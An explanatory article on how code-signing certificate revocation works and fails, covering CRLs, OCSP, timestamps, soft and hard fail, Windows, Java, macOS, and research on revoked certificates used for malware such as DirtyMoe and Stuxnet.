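# Certificate revocation failures in the signing of software, AI models and plugins

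## What does a signature on software prove, and what is revocation for?

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program so that a computer can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher is the person or organisation that signs and releases the program, and the verifier is the software that checks the signature, such as an operating system or an installer. Verifiers cannot identify every publisher on their own, so they rely on certificate authorities (CAs), organisations that confirm publishers' identities. A CA issues each publisher a code-signing certificate, a signed statement that binds the publisher's name to the public key used to check its signatures. Some developers of AI models and plugins now sign their files in similar ways.

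All of this depends on the publisher keeping secret the private key that makes the signatures. If a thief copies that key, or a fraudster gets a certificate under a false name, the CA should revoke the certificate. Revocation is the CA's announcement that nobody should trust the certificate any longer, even though it has not expired. Revocation often fails, and malicious files then keep passing the checks. Following an ordinary installer from the publisher to the user shows where it can fail.

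### From the publisher to the user

Suppose a small company wants to release an installer for Windows. It generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key secret. It can give the public key to anyone, since nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. The company sends the public key and proof of its identity to a certificate authority (CA), which returns a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the rules that CAs and software makers have agreed for publicly trusted certificates, require publishers to keep the private key in tamper-resistant hardware.

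When the installer is ready, a signing tool runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a short value of fixed length. Any change to the file produces a different hash. Signing a long file directly would be slow, so the tool signs the hash with the private key. It then bundles the signature and the certificate with the installer. In Authenticode, Microsoft's signature format for Windows, both can be stored inside the program file. The hash calculation skips the few fields that change when a signature is added.

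To sign a file F, the publisher hashes it with a function H and computes the signature s = Sign(private key, H(F)). The user's computer receives a file F′, which may differ from F. It computes H(F′) and uses the public key in the certificate to check whether s is a valid signature for that hash. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* describes this check as comparing two hashes, one recovered from the signature and one computed from the received file. If they match, the file is intact and the holder of the private key signed it.

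An attacker could still make a new pair of keys and a homemade certificate with the company's name on it. The verifier guards against this by following a chain of certificates. An intermediate CA signs the company's certificate, and a root CA, whose own certificate came with the operating system, signs the intermediate CA's certificate. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, explains that chains are necessary because a verifier starts with only a limited number of CA keys. A homemade certificate doesn't lead to a root the verifier knows, so Windows warns the user.

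### What a valid signature shows

According to the overview of Microsoft's 2008 Authenticode specification, a valid signature shows only that a file comes from a specific publisher and that nobody has altered it since signing. Vuorikoski (2026) quoted the overview in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post to a security mailing list. The signature does not establish the publisher's intent or the quality of the software. Microsoft (2013) also warned customers that a valid signature does not guarantee that a file is safe to run. The certificate identifies the publisher but does not certify any particular program, and the CA need never see the installer.

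A signature protects users by making the publisher accountable. Microsoft argues in its introduction that publishers who sign under their own names must answer for their software, which deters them from distributing harmful code. This holds only if the name is genuine and the publisher controls the key. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Many of the signatures were copied from other software or made with untrusted certificates, and these typically trigger an "Unknown developer" warning. Malware signed with a genuine certificate obtained by theft or deceit triggers no warning, and Windows presents it as the work of a "Verified Developer", as it would a legitimate program.

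The check shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the file. We can conclude that the company signed it only if we assume the company has kept anyone else from using its key.

### Why a stolen key makes revocation necessary

Once a thief has the key, every file the thief signs passes every test described so far. The hash matches, the signature verifies and the chain leads to a trusted root. Symantec's *Code Signing*, a security company's summary of research it took part in, describes this as an untrusted party masquerading as a trusted source. A thief can also sign many files with one key. Zhao and colleagues attributed 21,991 malicious files to 284 certificates whose keys attackers had stolen or gained access to, an average of about 77 files per certificate.

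*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) describes the trust model behind code signing as "default-valid", meaning that a verifier keeps trusting a certificate until somebody shows that it is compromised. Waiting for the certificate to expire is a poor remedy because, under the current rules, one issued since 1 March 2026 can last up to 460 days, and older ones may last longer. Even expiry does not end the danger, because of how timestamps work.

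The CA therefore has to withdraw the certificate early. The CA/Browser Forum requires it to do so within 24 hours of obtaining evidence of a key compromise, or reasonable assurance that the certificate signed malicious or seriously vulnerable code. The CA may wait longer if the maker of an operating system or similar platform asks for a delay because immediate revocation could do widespread damage.

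### How the verifier learns of a revocation

The certificate revocation list (CRL), the older of the two channels, is a signed file of revoked certificates that the CA publishes at regular intervals. Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and revocation date, and sometimes a reason. Every certificate should contain a distribution point, the web address of the list that covers it. The verifier downloads the list from there, checks the CA's signature and looks for the certificate's serial number. Because the list is signed, the CA can distribute it safely over untrusted servers and networks, which Cooper counts as an advantage. One drawback is size, since the verifier has to download the whole list to check one certificate.

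The other drawback is delay. Each list carries its date of issue and a next-update date. The CA must issue a new list by the next-update date, and a verifier can keep using its stored copy until then. For code-signing certificates, the CA must reissue the list at least every seven days, and the next-update date can be at most ten days after the date of issue. Microsoft gives an example of how Windows handles these dates. A CA issues a list on 3 November with a next-update date of 11 November, and publishes the next list on 7 November. Windows computers using the first list fetch the new one early, each at a random time between the evening of 7 November and the early hours of 11 November. If the CA revoked a certificate on 4 November and kept to this schedule, the revocation would reach some computers after three days and others after almost seven.

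The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the verifier check a single certificate instead. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies the exchange. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuing CA's name and public key to a server, whose address is usually in the certificate. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier must check that the signature is valid and that the answer is recent and concerns the right certificate. Error messages, such as a request to try again later, are unsigned, so a verifier cannot tell a real one from a forgery. Under the standard, the verifier should withhold acceptance until a proper answer arrives. Many verifiers follow a looser policy called soft fail and accept the file if no answer comes.

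OCSP can be faster than a weekly list, but the rules for code signing do not guarantee it. A CA may prepare its answers in advance and need only refresh them every four days, and an answer can remain usable for up to ten days. A CA does not have to offer OCSP for code-signing certificates. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, is the newest version of the standard for large systems. When a certificate contains both an OCSP address and a CRL address, it advises verifiers to try OCSP first and allows them to fall back on the CRL.

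### Programs outlive certificates

People install and run programs for years after release, long after a 460-day certificate has expired. If a signature became invalid when the certificate expired, the company would have to re-sign its old installers and distribute new copies. A trusted timestamp, which is a third party's signed proof that a signature existed at a given time, avoids this.

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the procedure. Soon after signing, the company's tool sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority. The authority never sees the installer. It adds the time from a reliable clock, signs the result and sends it back, and the tool stores this token with the signature. A verifier can then judge the signature as of the time in the token. Let t be that time, let the certificate run from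 a to b, and let r be the revocation date if there is one. The signature passes if

a ≤ t ≤ b, and either the CA has not revoked the certificate or t < r.

Suppose the company's certificate runs from 1 April 2026 to 1 April 2027. The company signs and timestamps its installer in May, a thief steals the key in September, and the CA revokes the certificate with a revocation date of 1 September. The May installer remains valid even in 2030, so the company doesn't have to sign it again. Malware that the thief signs and timestamps in October fails verification. If the CA never revokes the certificate, the October malware also remains valid in 2030, because its timestamp falls within the certificate's life.

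Revocation therefore matters even for expired certificates, but the general standards allow revocation information to be discarded after expiry. Cooper lets a CA remove an entry from its revocation list once the entry has appeared on one scheduled list after the certificate expires. Ito and colleagues let OCSP servers delete the records of expired certificates and advise verifiers not to ask about them. Santesson and colleagues define a "good" response as covering, at minimum, only certificates still within their validity period. Kim and colleagues conclude that a CA for code signing must keep its revocation information available permanently. Symantec remarked that this requirement is not always well understood.

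The general standards suit websites better than signed software. A browser checks a site's certificate at each connection and the check fails once the certificate expires, so a stolen key is mostly useless after that date. The certificate covers one site, or a few, and the owner can install a new one on the server. With code signing, thousands of files may depend on one certificate, on computers that the publisher cannot reach. Revoking it can disable legitimate programs along with the malware, which is why the CA/Browser Forum allows a revocation date that leaves files with earlier timestamps valid. Abuse is also harder to find, because researchers can scan the internet for website certificates but learn of signed malware only when somebody finds a copy.

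### Five steps that must all succeed

Kim and colleagues divide revocation into three roles: discovering the abuse, revoking the certificate with an effective date, and disseminating the revocation information. Dissemination involves both the CA and the verifier, and either can fail without the other. Dividing these roles further gives five steps.

1. Somebody discovers the abuse. This is often an antivirus company, a researcher or the publisher itself. Kim and colleagues found that the industry's rules did not clearly make it anyone's job.
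2. The CA revokes the certificate and sets the right revocation date. It must begin investigating a report within 24 hours. A date that is too late leaves malware valid, and one that is too early breaks honest software.
3. The CA publishes the revocation in its CRL, in its OCSP answers or in both, and keeps it available.
4. The verifier obtains the information, for which it needs an address in the certificate, a network connection and a server that responds.
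5. The verifier acts on what it has obtained and rejects the file. If it has obtained nothing, it either accepts the file (soft fail) or rejects it (hard fail).

A failure at any of these steps can leave the thief's signature valid, and no organisation controls all five. In many cases, the process fails before it reaches the verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that CAs had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign the malware in their collection. A verifier that checked every revocation list and server would have found no revocation for the rest.

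## What happens when the verifier does not check, or cannot reach the revocation server?

Suppose a CA has revoked a stolen certificate and published the revocation, and a user then opens a file that the thief signed. The verifier can still miss the revocation in three ways. It may never check the certificate's status, because its developers left the check out or somebody switched it off. It may send a request and get no answer, because the server is down or something is blocking the connection. Or the certificate may not contain an address where the verifier can check its status.

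If the verifier does not check for revocation, only its maker or whoever configures it can add the check. If it checks but gets no answer, it follows a policy set in advance, either soft fail, which accepts the file, or hard fail, which rejects it. If the certificate does not include a revocation server's address, one cannot be added later, because changing the certificate would invalidate the CA's signature on it.

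Microsoft's reference page *CertVerifyRevocation function (wincrypt.h)* lists different codes for a revoked certificate, for a revocation server that Windows could not connect to, and for a check that Windows could not carry out. A program that accepts a file after receiving one of the last two codes is following a policy, because it had the information it needed to refuse.

### Windows programs

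A Windows program can check a signature by calling the function WinVerifyTrust, and can choose how thorough the check will be. According to Microsoft's description of the options, the program can add revocation checks to the standard ones, or it can forbid Windows to fetch anything from the network. Mozilla forbade network lookups during these checks in Firefox 62, released in 2018. The developer responsible, ccorcoran, explained in *Digitally signed binary certificate verification hits the network* that a lookup could take a very long time and that Firefox did not need it for its purposes. Without network lookups, these checks can find a revocation only if Windows has already stored the data.

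Other settings control how Windows itself verifies signatures. Microsoft's *Using SetReg* describes a tool for changing them. The revocation check is on by default, according to Microsoft's table of these settings, but the tool can turn it off or let Windows approve certificates while the revocation server is offline. Microsoft's *WintrustSetRegPolicyFlags function (wintrust.h)* describes a function that gives programmers the same two options.

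When Windows does check, it first looks at stored OCSP responses and CRLs. If it finds nothing usable, it goes to the network. According to Microsoft's *How Certificate Revocation Works*, it usually tries OCSP addresses set by an administrator, then the OCSP addresses in the certificate, and finally the CRL addresses.

Kim and colleagues tested what Windows 7 and Windows 10 do when they cannot check for revocation, by opening several programs whose certificates contained no revocation address. Windows showed the normal prompt for a trusted file when a user ran one of these programs, and the user could find a message that revocation had not been checked only by inspecting the certificate by hand. Under the industry's rules at the time, a verifier that could not check a certificate should have treated the file as unsigned. They concluded that Windows typically follows soft fail, running the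 file unless it finds an explicit revocation.

User Account Control (UAC), the Windows prompt that appears when a program asks for administrator rights, may check even fewer places for revocations. *DirtyMoe*, a 2021 study by Avast (now part of Gen Digital) of the malware of that name, tested UAC on Windows 10 with a program signed with a revoked certificate. UAC showed a yellow prompt with an unknown publisher, which a user can click through. After the researchers manually imported the CA's revocation list into the computer's certificate store, UAC refused to run the program, without needing a network connection. They concluded that UAC consults only lists stored on the computer, and they found that Windows updates did not supply the lists in question.

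The second half of that experiment is convincing because importing the list changed the result. The first half is harder to interpret because Avast took the yellow prompt as a sign that UAC had not detected the revocation, whereas Kim and colleagues describe "unknown publisher" as the label Windows shows when it has detected one. On either reading, the user of an ordinary computer could still run the file.

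### The Windows kernel

Drivers are programs that let Windows work with hardware or control functions such as network traffic. Many run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a malicious driver can hide other malware from the user and security software. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have refused to load unsigned drivers. An attacker who wants to run code in the kernel therefore needs a signature that the kernel accepts.

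The DirtyMoe malware uses infected computers to mine cryptocurrency and flood websites with traffic, and it uses a signed driver to hide itself. Gen Digital's report lists three certificates that DirtyMoe's makers had used to sign the driver. Windows still loaded the driver, even though CAs had revoked one certificate each in 2011, 2014 and 2018.

The researchers gave two kinds of reason why the kernel loads drivers signed with revoked certificates. It loads drivers during startup, before the computer has a network connection and before the Windows certificate service is running, and startup has to be quick. Microsoft also wanted old drivers to keep working. The lack of a network would explain why the kernel makes no online check, but it would not prevent the kernel from reading a revocation list already on the disk. To test this, the researchers imported the list that covered DirtyMoe's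 certificate, as they had for UAC, and restarted the computer. The driver was still active. They inferred that the kernel very probably skips the revocation check altogether. They ran only one test with one driver, but the result rules out missing data as the explanation.

A revoked driver certificate was therefore still largely useful to attackers. Over the eight years to 2021, Avast recorded about 10,500 cases of files signed with the certificate revoked in 2011, with peaks in 2017 and 2020. Three quarters were drivers. That certificate had also expired in 2012, but the kernel ignored expiry dates too, so attackers could still use expired certificates leaked from Nvidia in 2022.

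In the early 2000s, Microsoft introduced cross-signing, a programme in which commercial CAs issued driver certificates that Windows accepted. Publishers kept the private keys, and thieves stole some of them. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, explained that Microsoft deprecated the programme in 2021 and that all its certificates have expired, yet the kernel continued to trust many of the drivers. Microsoft began to withdraw that trust with the April 2026 update. By default, the kernel will load only drivers that Microsoft has tested and signed itself, and an allow list of widely used older drivers from reputable publishers.

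The withdrawal takes effect on each computer only after an evaluation mode, in which Windows records the drivers that the new policy would block but still loads them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a computer running Windows 11 leaves this mode only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading a driver that breaks the policy. If it loads one, both counts return to zero. This protects people who depend on an old printer or laboratory instrument. It also seems to mean that Windows would never block a driver like DirtyMoe's on a computer that is already infected, because the driver loads at every start and resets the counts.

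The policy covers Windows 11 from version 24H2 and Windows Server from the 2025 edition. Once it is in force on those systems, the kernel rejects a driver such as DirtyMoe's because Microsoft did not sign it, whether or not a CA has revoked its certificate. Microsoft has in effect stopped relying on revocation for these drivers and replaced it with a list of exceptions. The policy does not apply to older versions of Windows or to ordinary programs.

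### Java's jarsigner

Developers usually distribute Java programs as JAR files, which they can sign and verify with jarsigner, a tool in the Java Development Kit (JDK). In April 2020 the security firm Certitude, working with Daniel Ostovary of SignPath, read jarsigner's source code in JDK 12. Certitude's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2020) reported that neither jarsigner nor any other part of the JDK automatically checked revocation lists. A thief could sign a JAR file with a stolen and revoked certificate, and a user who verified it with jarsigner would get no warning about the revocation.

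Oracle, which leads Java's development, told Certitude that it expected developers to call Java's revocation checker from their own programs. Certitude objected that people who run a verification tool almost certainly expect it to check for revocation, as the equivalent check for Windows programs often does. Some earlier versions of Java did check for it, at least for applets, the small programs that once ran inside web pages.

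In 2020, Oracle added a -revCheck option to jarsigner in JDK 15. *Add revocation checking to jarsigner* (Chao) specifies that, with this option, the tool contacts OCSP servers and downloads revocation lists, printing a message each time so that the user can see the check taking place. The option is still off by default in JDK 25, according to OpenJDK's manual page *jarsigner*. The manual adds that jarsigner responds to certificate problems by printing warnings, and that the user must add another option, -strict, to turn severe warnings into errors.

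Current versions can therefore detect a revoked certificate, but the basic verification command, used alone, still behaves in the way Certitude criticised. This matters most in automated systems, where a script may run the command thousands of times and nobody reads the warnings.

### macOS

On macOS, Apple both issues the code-signing certificates and makes the verifier. macOS doesn't recognise code-signing certificates from other CAs and normally blocks apps that use them, according to *Is that signing certificate still valid?* (2026), an article on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company. Gatekeeper is the component that decides whether a downloaded app may run. Since macOS 10.15, its default settings have required apps from outside Apple's App Store to be notarized and signed with an Apple-issued Developer ID certificate.

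For notarization, the publisher sends the finished app to Apple, which scans it for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* says that the ticket is independent of the signature, and anyone in the distribution chain can request one. Publishers usually attach ("staple") the ticket to the app so that Gatekeeper can check it without a network connection.

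Apple can withdraw trust from a Developer ID certificate or from a single file. Revoking a certificate affects everything the publisher signed with it, because macOS accepts an old signature only if the certificate was valid when the publisher signed and Apple has not revoked it since. A revocation ticket blocks one malicious file, even if Apple never notarized it. Apple may do both when it discovers new malware, according to its *Protecting against malware in macOS*.

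macOS regularly collects new revocation tickets in the background, more often than its daily checks for updates to its built-in antivirus software. For certificates, it once relied on a local database that Apple updated every couple of weeks. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS has checked app signatures online for over 2 years* (2020) reports that macOS stopped using this database in September 2019. Newer versions of macOS instead query Apple's OCSP server about the developer's certificate when the user opens an app.

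When somebody interferes with the network, background collection has an advantage over an online check, which needs a connection when the file is launched. A Mac that has already received a revocation ticket can block the file offline.

### The outage of November 2020

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS 11, Mac users around the world found that their apps took minutes to open or never started. Macs that had not installed macOS 11 had the same problem. It began at about 4 p.m. in New York and lasted around half an hour, according to Lawler (2020), in *Apple’s Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reports that the server failure lasted several hours.

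*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of reports from the time, includes posts by the Mac developer Jeff Johnson, who found the cause with a program that displays and blocks network connections. He found that trustd, a part of macOS, was trying to reach Apple's OCSP server, which was apparently overloaded. When he blocked the connection, the apps opened normally. AppleInsider reported that disconnecting the Mac from the internet had the same effect.

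Johnson's explanation was that macOS uses soft fail, which means that a Mac that cannot connect to the server gives up on the check and opens the app. During the outage, Macs evidently could connect but then had to wait for an answer, which was worse for users than being unable to connect. Soft fail spares users from an outage only if the verifier also stops waiting after a short time.

An attacker who could block the connection to Apple's server, as users did to work around the problem, could switch off the online certificate check. Revocation tickets already on the Mac would still work.

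The episode also drew attention to privacy. An OCSP query identifies the certificate, and so usually the app's developer, and carries the user's IP address. Macs sent these queries unencrypted, so others on the network could read them. The Eclectic Light Company pointed out that encrypting them was not a simple fix, because an encrypted connection relies on its own certificate, which the Mac would also have to check.

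Within days, Apple announced that it had stopped logging the addresses behind these queries, in a statement reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020). It also promised to introduce an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failure and a setting to let users opt out, all within a year. Apple moved the checks to an encrypted service, as *Apple Reneged on OCSP Privacy* (2022) noted, but did not add the setting. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) recorded that Apple removed the promises from its support page in September 2023. The setting was still missing in 2024, when OSNews criticised Apple for taking control away from users.

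The critics' complaint about a broken promise is fair, but a Mac whose owner had opted out would never query the server about certificates. The owner would depend only on revocation tickets and antivirus updates.

### Soft fail or hard fail?

PKI Solutions' *Ignore Revocation Checking* argues that administrators of Windows servers running an organisation's own CA often use soft fail to hide a fault they should repair. These servers have a setting to ignore offline revocation servers. Typically, somebody forgets to publish a new revocation list or a web address stops working, and an administrator who searches online for help with the error messages finds advice to turn them off. The company found the same advice in the installation guide for a VMware product. It thinks the administrator should republish the list or fix the address, because the internet standard treats a certificate as invalid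 when its revocation status cannot be checked.

That advice suits an organisation that runs both the CA and the computers that rely on it. Microsoft's *Specify if online OCSP/CRL checks are required for local trust anchors* describes an optional hard-fail policy for such a setting. The policy applies in the Edge browser to websites whose certificates come from CAs that the organisation itself has installed. But someone who buys a program from a small company cannot repair the CA's server. Kim and colleagues also point out that computers have many legitimate reasons to be offline.

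An illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a verifier makes N checks a day and the revocation server answers a fraction a of them. Hard fail then blocks

N × (1 − a)

launches a day for want of an answer. With one million checks and an availability of 99.9%, that is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 launches, nearly all of them of legitimate programs. The average also conceals how such failures arrive. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If all of that happened in one working day, hundreds of thousands of people might be unable to open their programs, much as Mac users were in 2020.

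Now suppose that 100 of the million daily launches involve malware with a revoked certificate. If server failures are accidental and affect 0.1% of checks, soft fail lets through one of these malware launches every ten days on average, while sparing 1,000 legitimate users a day from being blocked. However, an attacker who can block the victim's network can make every check fail, and soft fail then lets through all the malware on that network. The attacker can also forge an OCSP error message without cutting the connection, which has the same effect on a soft-fail verifier.

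The choice therefore depends on how much control the attacker has over the network. A criminal who emails malware to thousands of strangers usually has none before the first victim opens the file. Soft fail can stop that criminal if the verifier checks for revocation and the CA has revoked the certificate. An online check with soft fail offers little protection against an attacker who runs a hotel's Wi-Fi or has broken into a company's router, or against malware that is already running on the computer and tries to install a second program.

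Under hard fail, an attacker who overloads a CA's revocation server could stop legitimate programs on every computer that depends on that server. This gives the makers of general-purpose operating systems a plausible reason to prefer soft fail, but a bank or power company that controls its own servers has better reason to accept the interruptions. Under either policy, a verifier can make fewer live queries by keeping signed answers until they expire.

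### How often the information was missing in 2017

Either policy works better when revocation answers are rarely missing. Kim and colleagues measured how well CAs were supplying them in 2017. Nobody keeps a public register of code-signing certificates, so they extracted the certificates from signed files. The files came from Symantec, from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and from two collections used in earlier studies of malware and unwanted programs. From 965,114 signed samples, they obtained 145,582 different certificates that CAs had issued to publishers.

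The researchers found addresses in the certificates for 215 revocation lists that CAs used only for code signing, along with 131 OCSP addresses. They downloaded the lists once a day from 16 April to 10 September 2017 and recorded which entries appeared or disappeared. A second program queried the OCSP servers every 30 minutes with real certificates, because a server can be online and still fail to answer. The paper says the log of unreachable addresses began on 16 April in one place and on 10 August in another.

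Most certificates (94.1%) contained both a CRL address and an OCSP address, which verifiers use to check for revocation, but 788 had neither. The CA Thawte had issued 676 of these, all before 2003, which suggests an old practice that had mostly stopped. However, another CA, iTrusChina, issued such a certificate to Huawei in 2014. All 788 had expired by the time of the study, so nobody could use them to make new timestamped signatures. Files timestamped before the certificates expired remained valid, and if any of them was malware, revocation could not invalidate its signature.

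Other certificates contained addresses that no longer worked. 55 lists were unreachable for a day at least once during the study, though faults in the researchers' own network caused some of these failures. After they removed the doubtful cases, 13 lists remained that were never available. Five of those returned the standard "page not found" error. The researchers also found 15 unreachable OCSP addresses that had been run by eight CAs. AOL, for example, was a former CA that had stopped maintaining its servers.

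One company that resold certificates had closed that part of its business and let its web address lapse, and the address was for sale. Kim and colleagues warned that a buyer might be able to revoke all of that issuer's certificates or prevent any revocation. Preventing revocation is the more realistic danger, because a revocation list needs a valid signature. A buyer without the issuer's key could not forge a new list, but could easily publish nothing. Under soft fail, Windows would then accept the files without a warning, as it does during a brief network fault.

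The study also found cases in which a verifier checked a certificate's status and got a wrong answer. For 19 certificates issued by Go Daddy and its affiliate Starfield, the OCSP server reported the certificate as good while the CRL showed it as revoked. Windows tried OCSP first and did not check the CRL after a good answer. The researchers obtained files signed with these certificates, and Windows presented them as valid even though most antivirus companies classed them as malware. The choice between soft fail and hard fail makes no difference here, because the verifier did get an answer. Kim and colleagues recommended that Windows check both OCSP and the CRL.

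CAs removed 278 revoked certificates from 18 revocation lists. One reappeared after 106 days, but most never did. When the researchers asked why, one CA admitted that its system deleted entries once a certificate had expired, and it corrected the fault. The general internet standard allows such deletions, but they make the signatures on timestamped malware valid again.

If a certificate also had an OCSP address, Windows could usually still check there and detect the revocation. The CAs had issued 28,386 certificates that relied on one of the 18 lists, and 4,878 of them, all from GlobalSign, had no OCSP address. Windows could not detect that one of these had been revoked once its entry was deleted from the list. The current rules make OCSP optional for code signing, so a publisher's certificate can again depend on a single list, which makes it more important that the CA maintains that list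 carefully.

These numbers are nine years old, and several of the CAs have since closed or changed hands. The sample was also not random, because it drew heavily on files that security companies had noticed. The counts show that each kind of fault occurred at recognised CAs, but not how common such faults are today or how many people ran malware because of them.

### Networks with no connection

Factories, laboratories and military organisations often keep computers on networks that are not connected to the internet. A verifier there cannot reach any public revocation server, so a hard-fail policy would reject every file unless an administrator supplied the revocation data another way.

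Some rules exempt these networks. The US defence department's security settings for Java 8 require administrators to lock the revocation check so that users cannot change it. Tenable's *JRE8-UX-000160*, an automated compliance test, notes that the requirement does not apply on SIPRNet, a classified US network. Commercial products may make a similar allowance. BeyondTrust sells software that controls which Windows programs may run with administrator rights, and it lets customers sign the settings. BeyondTrust's *Behavior when Policy Certificate Verification Fails* explains that the software by default accepts a certificate whose status it cannot confirm. The company chose this default for laptops that spend long periods away from the office network. Customers who want stricter behaviour have to edit the Windows registry.

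A better method is for an administrator to download the revocation lists on a connected computer, copy them to a disk and import them on the isolated machines, which can check the CA's signature on each list. In Avast's experiment with UAC, Windows blocked the program offline once the researchers had imported the right list.

The administrator has to keep repeating this work, however, because a revocation list for code signing can be valid for at most ten days, and the network needs a current one from every CA whose certificates appear on it. If the administrator falls behind, a hard-fail verifier starts rejecting legitimate files, which tempts people to turn the check off, a problem PKI Solutions complained of. A soft-fail verifier keeps accepting files without warning that its information is out of date. Windows also lets administrators set their own OCSP addresses, so an isolated network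 could in principle run its own server, but somebody would still have to bring in fresh data.

Imported lists don't help every verifier. They made no difference to the Windows kernel in Avast's test, and jarsigner's revocation option works by making network connections. On an isolated Mac, a stapled ticket lets Gatekeeper approve an app that Apple has notarized, but the Mac can't receive a revocation ticket if Apple later issues one for that app.

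## Why does signed malware often stay valid after the abuse is discovered?

A verifier with a working connection and an up-to-date revocation list can still accept malware signed with a revoked certificate if the malware's timestamp is earlier than the revocation date. The CA often has to choose that date without knowing when the abuse began.

Most abused certificates never appear on a list at all, and in many cases the CA has lost the ability to add them.

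### How the revocation date decides which files survive

Suppose a CA issues a certificate to a software company on 1 January, and the company signs and timestamps an installer on 1 February. A thief then copies the key and uses it to sign and timestamp malware on 1 March. Unaware of the theft, the company signs an update on 1 April. In late May an antivirus company finds the malware and reports it. The CA publishes a revocation on 1 June and gives it that day's date.

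The malware still verifies because its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date of 1 June. The revocation stops only files the thief timestamps from that date onwards.

The CA can avoid this by publishing the entry on 1 June with an earlier revocation date. The table shows what happens to each file under three possible revocation dates.

| File and timestamp | Dated 1 June | Dated 1 March | Dated 1 January (hard revocation) |
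|---|---|---|---|
| Company's installer, 1 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Thief's malware, 1 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Company's update, 1 April | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

Setting the revocation date to 1 March stops the malware but invalidates the April update. Hard revocation, which sets the date at or before the start of the certificate's validity period, also invalidates the February installer, even though the company signed it before the theft. The company then has to get a new certificate, sign both files again and persuade its users to replace their copies.

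The 1 March date is right only if the CA knows about all the malware. If the thief had signed a second file on 20 February and kept it for later, that file would remain valid. Hard revocation would invalidate it even if nobody had found it.

One CA faced this choice over Stuxnet, a worm whose drivers were signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras reconstructed the history of one of the certificates in *Certified Malware* (2017). Its owner had signed legitimate programs before and after the date the malware was signed. The CA chose that date for the revocation, which invalidated all the legitimate programs signed after it.

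Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of the certificates with stolen keys were still used to sign harmless files after the theft, which suggests that the owners had not noticed. In these cases, any revocation date early enough to stop the malware also breaks some of the publisher's own software.

### The case for hard revocation

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) identified the problem by testing how Windows treats revoked certificates. A file with a timestamp earlier than the revocation date continued to pass, while a file with no timestamp failed as soon as the CA revoked the certificate, no matter when the publisher had signed it. Attackers can easily get timestamps, because the timestamp services the paper examined were free and did not ask users to identify themselves.

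The researchers called a revocation dated after the certificate's issue a "soft revocation". They thought it reasonable for a stolen key, because files signed before the theft are harmless. It works badly against a criminal who has obtained a certificate under a false name. The criminal can sign and timestamp a large stock of malware before releasing any of it. By the time somebody finds the first sample, the timestamps are months old, and a revocation dated to the discovery leaves the whole stock valid.

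Kotzias and colleagues proposed that CAs use hard revocation in these cases. There are no legitimate files to protect, and the CA needs no new technology, only an earlier date in an existing field. The criminal cannot escape by backdating the malware, because the timestamp authority supplies the time and a timestamp from before the certificate's first day is invalid.

The researchers also saw two drawbacks. Hard revocation conceals the date on which the CA learned of the abuse, and some CAs may be glad to hide how long they took to act. A criminal can also falsely report the key as stolen and ask for a soft revocation, which leaves the existing malware valid. The researchers suggested that CAs track publishers' past revocations and share this information with one another.

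CAs seldom used hard revocation at first. In their 2018 study of revocation, Kim and colleagues found 5,410 revoked certificates, 82.8% of which CAs had revoked softly. In 132 cases, the revocation date was later than the certificate's expiry date. Such a revocation cannot invalidate any properly timestamped file, because the timestamp must be no later than the expiry date and is therefore always earlier than the revocation date.

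Zhao and colleagues found hard revocation in 941 of 1,354 cases (69.5%) in their 2026 study. CAs have probably become more willing to use it, although the earlier figure covers revocations for any reason, including a publisher closing down, while the later one covers only certificates that had signed timestamped malware.

When CAs pick a later revocation date, they usually pick one too late to cover all the known malware. Zhao and colleagues checked whether each of 1,354 revocation dates was early enough to cover the oldest malware they had found for that certificate. In 322 cases (23.78%) it was not, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. A hard revocation cannot fail this test, so all 322 errors must come from the 413 certificates that CAs revoked softly, an error rate of 78%.

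Kim and colleagues reported a much lower rate in 2018, with 45 wrong dates among 891 soft revocations, or 5.1%, though a summary table in the same paper gives 62 certificates. The errors ranged from one day to 1,019 days. Most of the 891 certificates may never have signed malware, in which case their revocation dates could not have been wrong. Both studies could also detect a mistake only if their data included a sample of the malware that stayed valid, so the true rates may be higher.

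The 78% figure strongly supports hard revocation whenever a CA is unsure of the date. The argument is weaker for a publisher that has thousands of legitimate files in use and good records of when the theft took place. There is little reason to avoid hard revocation for certificates that criminals obtained by deceit, and CAs seem to agree. Zhao and colleagues found that about 96.5% of the revoked certificates they classed as issued under a stolen or invented identity had been hard revoked.

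### What the industry's rules require

The CA/Browser Forum leaves the choice of revocation date to the CA, which must investigate after a key compromise or the signing of malware and backdate the revocation if it considers that appropriate. The CA should consult the publisher to limit the damage to legitimate programs. For a stolen key, the date should be the first on which a compromise is suspected. If the CA later learns that the abuse began sooner, it may, but need not, correct the date in its next revocation list and OCSP responses.

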